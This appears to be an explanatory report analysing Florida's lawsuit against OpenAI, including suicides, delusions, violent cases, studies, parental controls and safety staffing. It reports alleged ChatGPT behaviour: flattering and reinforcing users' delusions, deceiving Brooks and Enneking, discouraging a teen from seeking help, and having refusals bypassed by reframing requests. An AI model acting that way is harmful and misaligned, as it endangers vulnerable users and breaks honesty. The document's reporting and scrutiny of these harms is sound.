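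Florida alleges that ChatGPT "advised" Abugharbieh on disposing of bodies and changing a car's identification number. Independent reports support a narrower claim. According to WUSF's *What to know about how the suspect in the killing of 2 USF students used ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors said in court records that, before the students disappeared, he had asked about disposing of a body. Gadget Review's *What Happens if You Throw a Human in a Dumpster?* described an April 13 exchange in which ChatGPT answered that the situation sounded dangerous and the user asked how anyone would find out. ChatGPT's answer was a caution rather than advice, although it may have been more helpful in other exchanges.

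State prosecutors have joined the local team to examine the conversations, FOX 13 News reported in *USF student murders lead to first-of-its-kind probe into AI's role*. The prosecutors want to know whether ChatGPT contributed to the crimes and whether OpenAI bears any responsibility. Pusateri called the killings "a terrible crime" and said OpenAI would do what it could to support the police.

Abugharbieh allegedly used ChatGPT a year after the Florida State shooting, so the case could help Florida show that the danger persists. To do that, the state needs to show both what he asked and how ChatGPT responded.

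### Other violent cases in the complaint

The Florida Attorney General's Office also describes violence outside the state. These cases could help show that OpenAI knew of the risk, though they cannot establish that Floridians were harmed.

Matthew Livelsberger blew up a vehicle outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. Las Vegas police had already said, days after the explosion, that he used it to look for information. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

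Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to Florida, ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy to suspect her of poisoning him and found symbols of her and a demon on a food receipt. Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations online, so journalists had a source independent of the later lawsuits. This case is a clearer example of alleged sycophancy than the Florida State shooting because Soelberg had delusions that needed challenging, and ChatGPT seems to have reinforced them.

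In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar attacked a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Florida's complaint alleges that Van Rootselaar killed nine people after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, but it gives no details of those conversations. Canadian police counted eight victims, so the state's figure appears to include Van Rootselaar, who also died.

Florida also cites a test that Mother Jones published in May 2026, in which a reporter simulated planning a mass shooting and ChatGPT gave advice about a weapon. Because the test is more recent than Ikner's 2025 messages, it may give a court better evidence of how the current product behaves.

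### When OpenAI alerts the police

OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it identified Ikner's account and "proactively shared this information with law enforcement". It hasn't said publicly whether its systems flagged any of his messages before the attack, and it didn't answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system works or when it contacted the police. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never referred the conversations for human review.

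OpenAI described its general policy on threats of violence in August 2025, four months after the shooting. It said human reviewers examine conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police. It said it was not reporting cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

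Under this policy, OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 over violent content but did not tell Canadian police, because it judged that the messages did not reveal a credible and imminent plan. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, it told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account.

That history could help Florida argue that OpenAI was able to detect some dangerous users and set its threshold for reporting them too high. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would have caught Ikner, whose published messages don't state a plan. A threshold low enough to catch him would probably also lead OpenAI to report many people who didn't intend to hurt anyone.

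## The suicides and other deaths attributed to ChatGPT

Florida also blames ChatGPT for harm to its users. The state's lawyers rely mainly on the cases of six people. Three died by suicide and one died of an accidental overdose, all between April and August 2025. The other two survived a period of delusion. Only one of the six, Joshua Enneking, lived in Florida.

| Person | Home | What happened | Who sued | Position in December 2026 |
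|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | California | Suicide, April 2025 | Parents, August 2025 | In the coordinated California proceeding |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Texas | Suicide, July 2025 | Parents, November 2025 | In the coordinated California proceeding |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | Florida | Suicide, August 2025 | Mother, November 2025 | In the coordinated California proceeding |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Texas, according to Florida; a student in California | Accidental overdose, May 2025 | Parents, May 2026 | Filed in San Francisco |
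| Allan Brooks, 48 | Ontario, Canada | Survived delusions | Brooks, November 2025 | In the coordinated California proceeding |
| Eugene Torres, 42 | New York | Survived delusions | Not among the plaintiffs in the February 2026 coordination order | None known |

For these six people, the state's lawyers cite the families' lawsuits and news articles, so someone else had already selected most of the quotations.

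### Adam Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided to it that he wanted to die. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also argued that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

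In the exchange that seems worst for OpenAI, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. It also told him how to hide an injury. Besides supplying information, these answers discouraged a step that might have brought help.

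Florida's lawyers overstate the case in two places. They allege that ChatGPT wrote Adam's suicide note, while his parents allege that it offered to draft one. They also allege that ChatGPT never refused to take part in his discussions. His parents say it sometimes responded with crisis-line messages, which Adam learned to get around with a hint from ChatGPT.

OpenAI answered the parents' suit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and warn users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to contact a crisis line (in the United States, 988 by phone or text) or someone he trusted. It also said his chats described suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and pleas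 for help that people around him had ignored.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this answer disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. He added that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to help with the note.

The terms of use are OpenAI's weakest argument against Florida, because the state never agreed to them and accuses the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers without checking anyone's age. The referrals deserve more weight because they contradict the idea that ChatGPT only ever encouraged Adam. But by his parents' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count and the count of referrals could both be right. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how often a referral came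 alongside an answer that undercut it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But he had described them to ChatGPT, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking

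On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the claims included assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter.

One of the suits concerns Zane Shamblin, a recent university graduate in Texas. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). During his last conversation, Shamblin said repeatedly that he had left a note and was preparing to die. "I'm not here to stop you," ChatGPT replied, in one of the messages the Florida Attorney General's Office quoted.

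Florida's lawyers took these messages from a CNN article, which also reported that ChatGPT gave Shamblin a crisis line number, but only after about four and a half hours of conversation. Florida's summary omits this, though the delay arguably helps the state because it shows that a safeguard existed but worked far too late. The last conversation is weaker evidence of why Shamblin wanted to die, since he had already written the note. To explain that, his parents have to rely on the preceding months, when they say ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family.

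Joshua Enneking was a Floridian, so his case should matter most to Florida, but the passage about him in the state's complaint doesn't mention where he was from. His mother, Karen, sued in San Francisco. Florida alleges that ChatGPT called him "a pathetic excuse for a human being". The state's lawyers don't say whether he had asked for insults. If he had, that could affect how a jury understood the message, but it would hardly make the message safe for a suicidal man.

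A different exchange may be more useful to the state. ChatGPT allegedly told Enneking that it would alert the authorities if he described an imminent and specific plan, but then didn't. OpenAI's stated policy in the month he died was not to report self-harm to the police. If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT misinformed a Florida consumer about what OpenAI would do in an emergency. The state could present that as deception under FDUTPA without proving why he died.

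Both families accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and argue that breaking it is itself proof of negligence. Proving that OpenAI acted deliberately is difficult for them, as proving intent is for the Florida prosecutors investigating the 2025 shooting.

### Sam Nelson

Nobody alleges that Nelson meant to die. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and never warned him that the combination could kill. Over a longer period, it had allegedly given him personal tips on getting high and suggested increasingly dangerous mixtures.

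Nelson, whom Florida calls a "Texas teen", was a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that he died in California on May 31, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. They describe ChatGPT as an unlicensed medical adviser and accuse the company of removing safety measures to keep people using the chatbot.

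This is probably the easiest of the four deaths to connect to an answer from ChatGPT. A toxicology report can identify the drugs, and the chat log can show whether he asked about them beforehand and how ChatGPT answered. OpenAI could still argue that he would have taken them anyway. That argument would be weaker if he asked whether the mixture was safe and took it only after ChatGPT told him it was.

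### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, started talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. Over several weeks, it persuaded him that he had made a historic discovery and broken the encryption that protects digital communications. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him it wasn't. It told him to warn government agencies, and when they didn't reply, it said a security agency was probably watching him.

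Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed the conversation. According to the state, he found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Those figures measure sycophancy directly and are better evidence of it than a few alarming quotations.

Unlike the other cases, Brooks's involves a purchase. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, ChatGPT told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Consumer-protection law typically deals with customers who pay because of a false statement. But Brooks is Canadian, so Florida would need to find a similar customer in the state.

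Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was living in a false reality like the one in *The Matrix*. ChatGPT told him he was one of the "souls seeded into false systems" to wake others up. He asked whether he could survive an act that would have killed him. ChatGPT answered that he could if he truly believed it, but he didn't try.

Unlike the people who died, both men can be questioned about what they believed and why. Brooks can testify about whether he would have contacted those agencies without ChatGPT's encouragement. His memory isn't perfect evidence, particularly now that he is suing, but OpenAI's lawyers can question him under oath.

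### The coordinated cases in California

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including those over Raine, Shamblin, Enneking and Brooks (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and legal disputes that the cases share, but each case can still go to a separate trial.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. The Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until another judge took over. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts. Florida may benefit from the testimony if it becomes public.

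The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirmed that the cases would go to San Francisco. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 of them, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Nelson's suit is in the same court and has some of the same lawyers, so it has probably joined these cases. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the Tech Justice Law Project expected four suits filed in October to join as well.

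One of those four is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose father described his son's conversations with ChatGPT in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Habib died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine died and seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and failed to end the conversation. The case might help Florida tie its claims to newer models, although it too comes from outside the state.

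OpenAI has called the suits over suicides and delusions "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and says it is working with mental health experts, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. On the day Florida sued, the company emphasized its protections for minors, including software that estimates a user's age and a more restricted version of ChatGPT when the estimate is uncertain. Of the six people in Florida's main examples, only Raine was a minor, so those protections would have done little for the other five.

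### What a chat log can show about a death

A chat log can show what someone typed, what ChatGPT answered and when. It can show that an answer was dangerous, that a crisis message was missing or late, and that OpenAI's systems had received many warning signs from the user. It can also show how the conversations changed over time, for instance from homework to daily talk of suicide.

A chat log can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for that reason, so long conversations before a death could be a symptom of the crisis, a cause of it, or both. A log also leaves out most of a person's life. Researchers who study individual suicides interview relatives and read medical records, because illness, medication, loss and isolation may all contribute. Some people also exaggerate to a chatbot, test its reactions or write things they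 don't mean.

Experts could send the same messages to a model with stronger safeguards. This test would show that OpenAI could have given a safer answer, which is important for proving a defect, but it wouldn't show how the person would have responded to that answer.

In their request for coordination, the families' lawyers attributed all five deaths then at issue to the same list of harms, including "AI-related delusional disorder". Brooks and Torres plainly had delusions, but the published messages from Raine show despair rather than a loss of contact with reality.

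The lawyers' wording may reflect an old legal rule. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions when the defendant had custody or care of the person, as a hospital does, or when the wrong caused a mental illness that led to the suicide. A family that can prove ChatGPT caused delusions therefore has a better chance than one that can prove only that it gave terrible answers to someone already in despair.

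Florida could prove causation by showing that a death probably would not have happened without OpenAI's wrongful conduct, even if illness or grief also contributed. The best evidence for that in the six cases is Adam Raine's wish to be found and stopped, because it suggests that a different answer from ChatGPT might have changed what he did next. No verdict has resolved the question of causation for chatbots in general, and Character.AI settled several families' suits in January 2026 before a jury could decide it.

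### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that share was about 1.2 million people a week.

That number counts people who wrote to ChatGPT about suicide, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. It includes any who had planned suicide before they opened the app and any whom ChatGPT persuaded to seek help. The same person can appear in several weeks' figures, so multiplying by 52 would exaggerate the yearly total. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false alarms.

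Suicidal planning is also common enough without chatbots to account for a figure of this size. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. In September 2025, Altman did a similar calculation for deaths. He reasoned that if 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, about 1,500 of those who died had probably used it. His estimate assumes that ChatGPT's users resemble everyone else, and it would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide.

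To measure ChatGPT's effect on deaths, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or who used versions with different safeguards. OpenAI's October figures included a comparison of two versions' answers, but not of deaths among their users. On a set of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 77 percent of the time. An updated version raised that to 91 percent, still failing about one time in eleven.

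The estimate is more useful to Florida as evidence of what OpenAI knew. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people, it would have failed 12,000 people a week. If Floridians show signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as users overall, about 1,500 of every million weekly users in the state would show them. The state has named only one Floridian among its suicide cases, and OpenAI's records may be the best place to look for others.

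## What research shows about ChatGPT, teenagers and thinking

The Florida Attorney General's lawyers also cite more than a dozen studies and surveys to argue more broadly that ChatGPT addicts minors and weakens people's ability to think. In the five that matter most, researchers studied adults who used ChatGPT, teenagers who used a different chatbot, or chatbots' answers to fictional teenagers, but not actual minors using ChatGPT.

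### Loneliness and dependence

The state's main evidence on dependence among ChatGPT users is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use the chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also had some participants discuss personal matters and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their topics. The participants averaged about 40 years old and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day.

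Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the version of the chatbot they used. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that neither voice nor conversation topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

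People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but that is a correlation, because nobody assigned them to use it more. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as a breakup, may have caused both. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

Florida reports the correlation accurately, in nearly the researchers' words. But its lawyers leave out that the assigned conditions had no significant effect, although they cite the revised title. They also say that a study of teenage addiction "corroborates" the trial, but a study of teenagers can do little to confirm a result about middle-aged adults. They overlook that four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which helps Florida's case because it means the company knew by March 2025 that the heavier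 users in its own trial were lonelier and more dependent.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the comparison group that the MIT trial lacked. Participants spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen first-year university student, or writing a short journal entry. 404 Media reported that only texting with a person had a significant effect on loneliness, which isn't evidence that Sam did harm. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that chatbots might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Dunn's laboratory also followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that heavier chatbot use was correlated with greater loneliness, which doesn't show that one caused the other.

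### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play a friend, partner or fictional person. People can use ChatGPT this way too, but it is mainly a general assistant. Florida's lawyers often blur the difference with phrases such as "AI chatbots like ChatGPT".

To support the addiction claim, Florida's lawyers say researchers at Drexel University found that teenagers were becoming unhealthily attached to "AI such as ChatGPT". But the study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The researchers searched the forum for words such as "obsess", "craving" and "unhealthy". They then used an OpenAI model, the company's only part in the study, to pick out posts by 13- to 17-year-olds,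 and checked its choices by hand.

The researchers compared the posts with a standard list of six signs of behavioral addiction:

- The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience).
- The person uses it to change their mood.
- They need more and more of it (tolerance).
- They feel bad without it (withdrawal).
- It conflicts with the rest of their life.
- They go back to it after quitting (relapse).

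The researchers found all six among the posts, along with lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Florida reports these findings correctly but gets the product wrong. Because the researchers searched for posts about overuse, they can't say how common it is. They themselves avoided calling the teenagers addicts.

In September 2026, Drexel researchers published a larger study, also about AI companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is based on 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to explore their identity and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. They felt guilt and grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. If the same is true of ChatGPT, reminding users that it is a machine would be a weak safeguard.

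Florida also combines the two kinds of chatbot when it describes a test by Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support six bad ideas. One was a depressed 15-year-old girl who wanted to spend a month in her bedroom without human contact and then join her AI friends "in eternity", a euphemism for suicide. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position. He counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

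| Chatbot | Type | Bad ideas endorsed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General assistant | 1 |
| Gemini | General assistant | 1 |
| Life Coach Robin | Customized ChatGPT | 1 |
| Abby | Therapy app | 1 |
| Talkie | Therapy app | 1 |
| Earkick Panda | Therapy app | 3 |
| Shane | Character.AI role-play | 1 |
| Psychologist by Blazeman | Character.AI role-play | 3 |
| Replika | Companion | 3 |
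| Nomi AI | Companion | 5 |

Clark gives the total as 19 endorsements out of 60, though his tables add up to 20. Florida's lawyers write that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported the girl's wish for eternity and a relationship with an older teacher 30 percent of the time each. Each percentage means that three of the ten chatbots agreed, not that any one chatbot agreed 30 percent of the time. ChatGPT endorsed only one idea, probably her plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, which nine chatbots supported. That was still a bad answer to give a depressed girl who had stopped her treatment, and the state could have said so without attributing the failures of Nomi and Replika to ChatGPT.

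The state's lawyers also quote a chatbot telling a supposed teenager who heard voices that a trip into the woods sounded like "a fun adventure". They don't name the chatbot, and the Stanford article they cite is about AI companions.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots produced small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. The trials tested chatbots as a way of improving health, so OpenAI can't assume that an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT has the same benefit.

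### Fake teenage accounts on ChatGPT

Florida has more direct evidence from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tested ChatGPT. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), the group opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds with problems involving mental health, eating disorders and drugs, and used a list of 20 prompts for each. It also ran the prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers and collected 1,200 responses. It classified 638, or 53 percent, as harmful. Nearly half of the harmful responses came with a follow-up that encouraged more dangerous behavior, according to Education Week (2025).

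The state describes this test fairly, and its account closely follows *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), an Associated Press story published by PBS. AP reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote suicide notes for one of the invented girls.

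The group chose its prompts because they were dangerous, so the 53 percent failure rate doesn't measure how often real teenagers get such answers. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often change its response by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend, which a 13-year-old could easily think to do.

The test's age is a bigger problem because Florida wants an order against current models. The results came out on August 6, 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5 and several weeks before it introduced parental controls. The 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that chatbots have since become significantly better at answering explicit statements about suicide from simulated teenagers. It also found that most chatbots offered crisis resources, though it described serious failures to detect risk. Florida's claim that "every investigation" of adolescents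 and ChatGPT has reached the same result is therefore wrong.

### Thinking and memory

Florida's claim about thinking rests mainly on a second MIT study. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp, to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote short essays. Eighteen people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Each wrote three essays in separate sessions. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT worked without it and those who had used no tools could use ChatGPT.

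The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they later wrote unaided, their connectivity was still lower than that of people who had worked without tools from the start. But only 18 people took part in that later session, and they were rewriting essays on familiar topics.

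Florida's lawyers say that 83 percent of AI users "were unable to remember a passage they had just written". That is 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group, and the figure comes from the first session, when they didn't expect to be asked for a quotation. In the second session, most of the group said they could quote their essays. In *Comment on*, their critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) doubted that quoting was a good test of learning, because someone can forget the exact words of a sentence and still remember the argument.

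The lawyers' next claim, that brain activity "was almost halved", is worse. Kosmyna's team counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. As Stanković and colleagues pointed out, a group can have fewer of these connections without having less brain activity. They estimated that the study's design required about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as it had. They also couldn't tell whether the team had properly corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, some of which would look significant by chance. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any outside tool weakens memory.

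Kosmyna has been more cautious than Florida about what her study shows. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she said that it did not show "dumbness in the brain" and could not determine whether habitual use changes thinking in the long term. She added that more connectivity may mean that someone is engaged or that they are thinking inefficiently. On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, she and Hauptmann describe the conclusions as preliminary and warn that they may not apply to tasks other than writing essays.

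Florida nevertheless says the MIT team discovered that heavy reliance on AI may contribute to "cognitive atrophy". An EEG recorded while someone writes a 20-minute essay can't detect atrophy. Another of the state's sources for the atrophy claim is a 2024 article described in its title as "a reflection". The state also cites a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft as proof that excessive use "leads to" weaker judgment, but the survey relied on workers' reports of their own mental effort and didn't test their judgment over time.

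Stronger evidence appeared in 2026, from an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, software that adjusts exercises to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could answer for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026). This study is far larger than the EEG experiment and concerns actual schoolwork. It supports a narrower claim than Florida's, that students who let a chatbot do their exercises learn less from them, not that they lose the ability to think.

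How students use ChatGPT probably matters too. In the EEG study, people who had first written unaided showed better recall and more widespread brain activity when they switched to ChatGPT. Florida's lawyers don't mention this result, but it comes from the same small fourth session as the result they do use, so they can't reasonably accept only one of them.

### Parental controls and age prediction

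OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. A parent or teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept. Once linked, the teenager's account has stricter limits on graphic content and on sexual or violent role-play. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory, voice and image features. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

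Parents can't read the conversations. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case. They can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification if they find signs of acute distress.

Florida's lawyers object that linking is voluntary, that alerts go only to linked parents in "limited situations", and that parents cannot ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT. Those descriptions are accurate. The last restriction has a reasonable purpose, since a teenager might not ask about abuse at home if a parent could read the question. Making linking voluntary is harder to defend, because the teenagers most determined to hide their conversations can refuse the invitation or open another account.

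To address that problem, OpenAI began introducing age prediction on consumer accounts in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 based on the age they gave, how long the account has existed, when they are active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, the teenage protections apply. Adults who are wrongly given these protections can prove their age, for instance with a selfie. In December 2025, OpenAI had already added principles for users under 18 to its written rules for how its models should behave.

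Florida's lawyers allege that free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". They are largely right about verification. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found in 2025 that ChatGPT required users to be at least 13 but didn't check their ages, and a teenager whom the age prediction software now mistakes for an adult still doesn't have to prove their age. But the claim about gatekeeping is wrong, because age prediction covers free accounts and began more than four months before Florida sued.

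The state could have described gaps in the system instead. The software has much less information about someone who chats without an account. It also sorts users by whether they are over or under 18, while the state's claim about children's data concerns children under 13. In a survey the state cites, 9 percent of 8- and 9-year-olds used AI chatbots. To keep all these children off ChatGPT, along with the teenagers Florida also wants to exclude, OpenAI would probably have to require proof of age from adults too.

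## The allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety

Florida's lawyers allege that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT could be dangerous but rushed new versions to market to attract investors and stay ahead of Google. The state can win its deception claim without proving a motive. To collect civil penalties, however, it must show that the violations were willful, and proof that the company knew of a danger and rushed anyway would help.

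Some of the evidence is strong because it consists of OpenAI's own documents and signed public statements. Much of the rest comes from anonymous employees, and the state cites no source for two of its most damaging claims about the launch of GPT-4o.

### Money and structure, 2015 to 2025

The Florida Attorney General's Office begins with OpenAI's 2015 promise to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It contrasts this with a 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The diary is well documented, because Brockman had to read entries from it to a jury in May 2026, during Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. But Brockman's private wish to be rich, five years before ChatGPT existed, is poor evidence of how OpenAI later tested the chatbot.

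OpenAI's corporate changes in 2019 and 2025 are public record. The state adds that the Japanese company SoftBank invested $40 billion, half of it on condition that OpenAI lift its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish restructuring. But it did not finish until October 2025, after all four deaths in the state's main examples. Florida therefore has to argue that the prospect of the money, rather than the new structure, affected decisions about safety.

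### The superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike co-led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power used to build and run models.

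Florida's lawyers date this promise to 2022, although they quote from the 2023 announcement. They also say OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power. The company had promised 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of the total whenever it bought more chips.

OpenAI seems to have fallen well short even of that. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to the promised amount and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

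The state's more precise figure, 1 to 2 percent, comes from an April 2026 article in The New Yorker. The same numbers appear in Kahn's article, but only as an example of how OpenAI might interpret its promise, with 1 or 2 percent provided in each of three years and most of the rest in the fourth. One of his sources said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent.

If OpenAI had spread the promised computing power evenly over four years, the team would have received about 4 percent of the July 2023 total in the ten months before the company dissolved it. The 1 to 2 percent reported by The New Yorker's sources would be less than half of that, assuming they were measuring against the same total. If they meant a share of OpenAI's later, larger supply, the shortfall was smaller.

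Leike's resignation statement is stronger evidence because he published it under his own name. In May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team at about the same time and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by late August, though the departures alone don't show why each person left.

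Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes". They wanted to focus on testing models under development rather than on theories about controlling future ones.

The superalignment team was not responsible for ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. When OpenAI announced the team, it said separate work covered the safety of current models, including "addiction and overreliance". Florida can use the broken promise to argue that OpenAI's safety commitments were unreliable, but more chips for this team would probably not have changed what ChatGPT told Adam Raine.

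### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, by Palazzolo and Huang, suggested that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned of Google's plans early in 2024 and moved its own launch forward, which made proper testing impossible. It also alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time.

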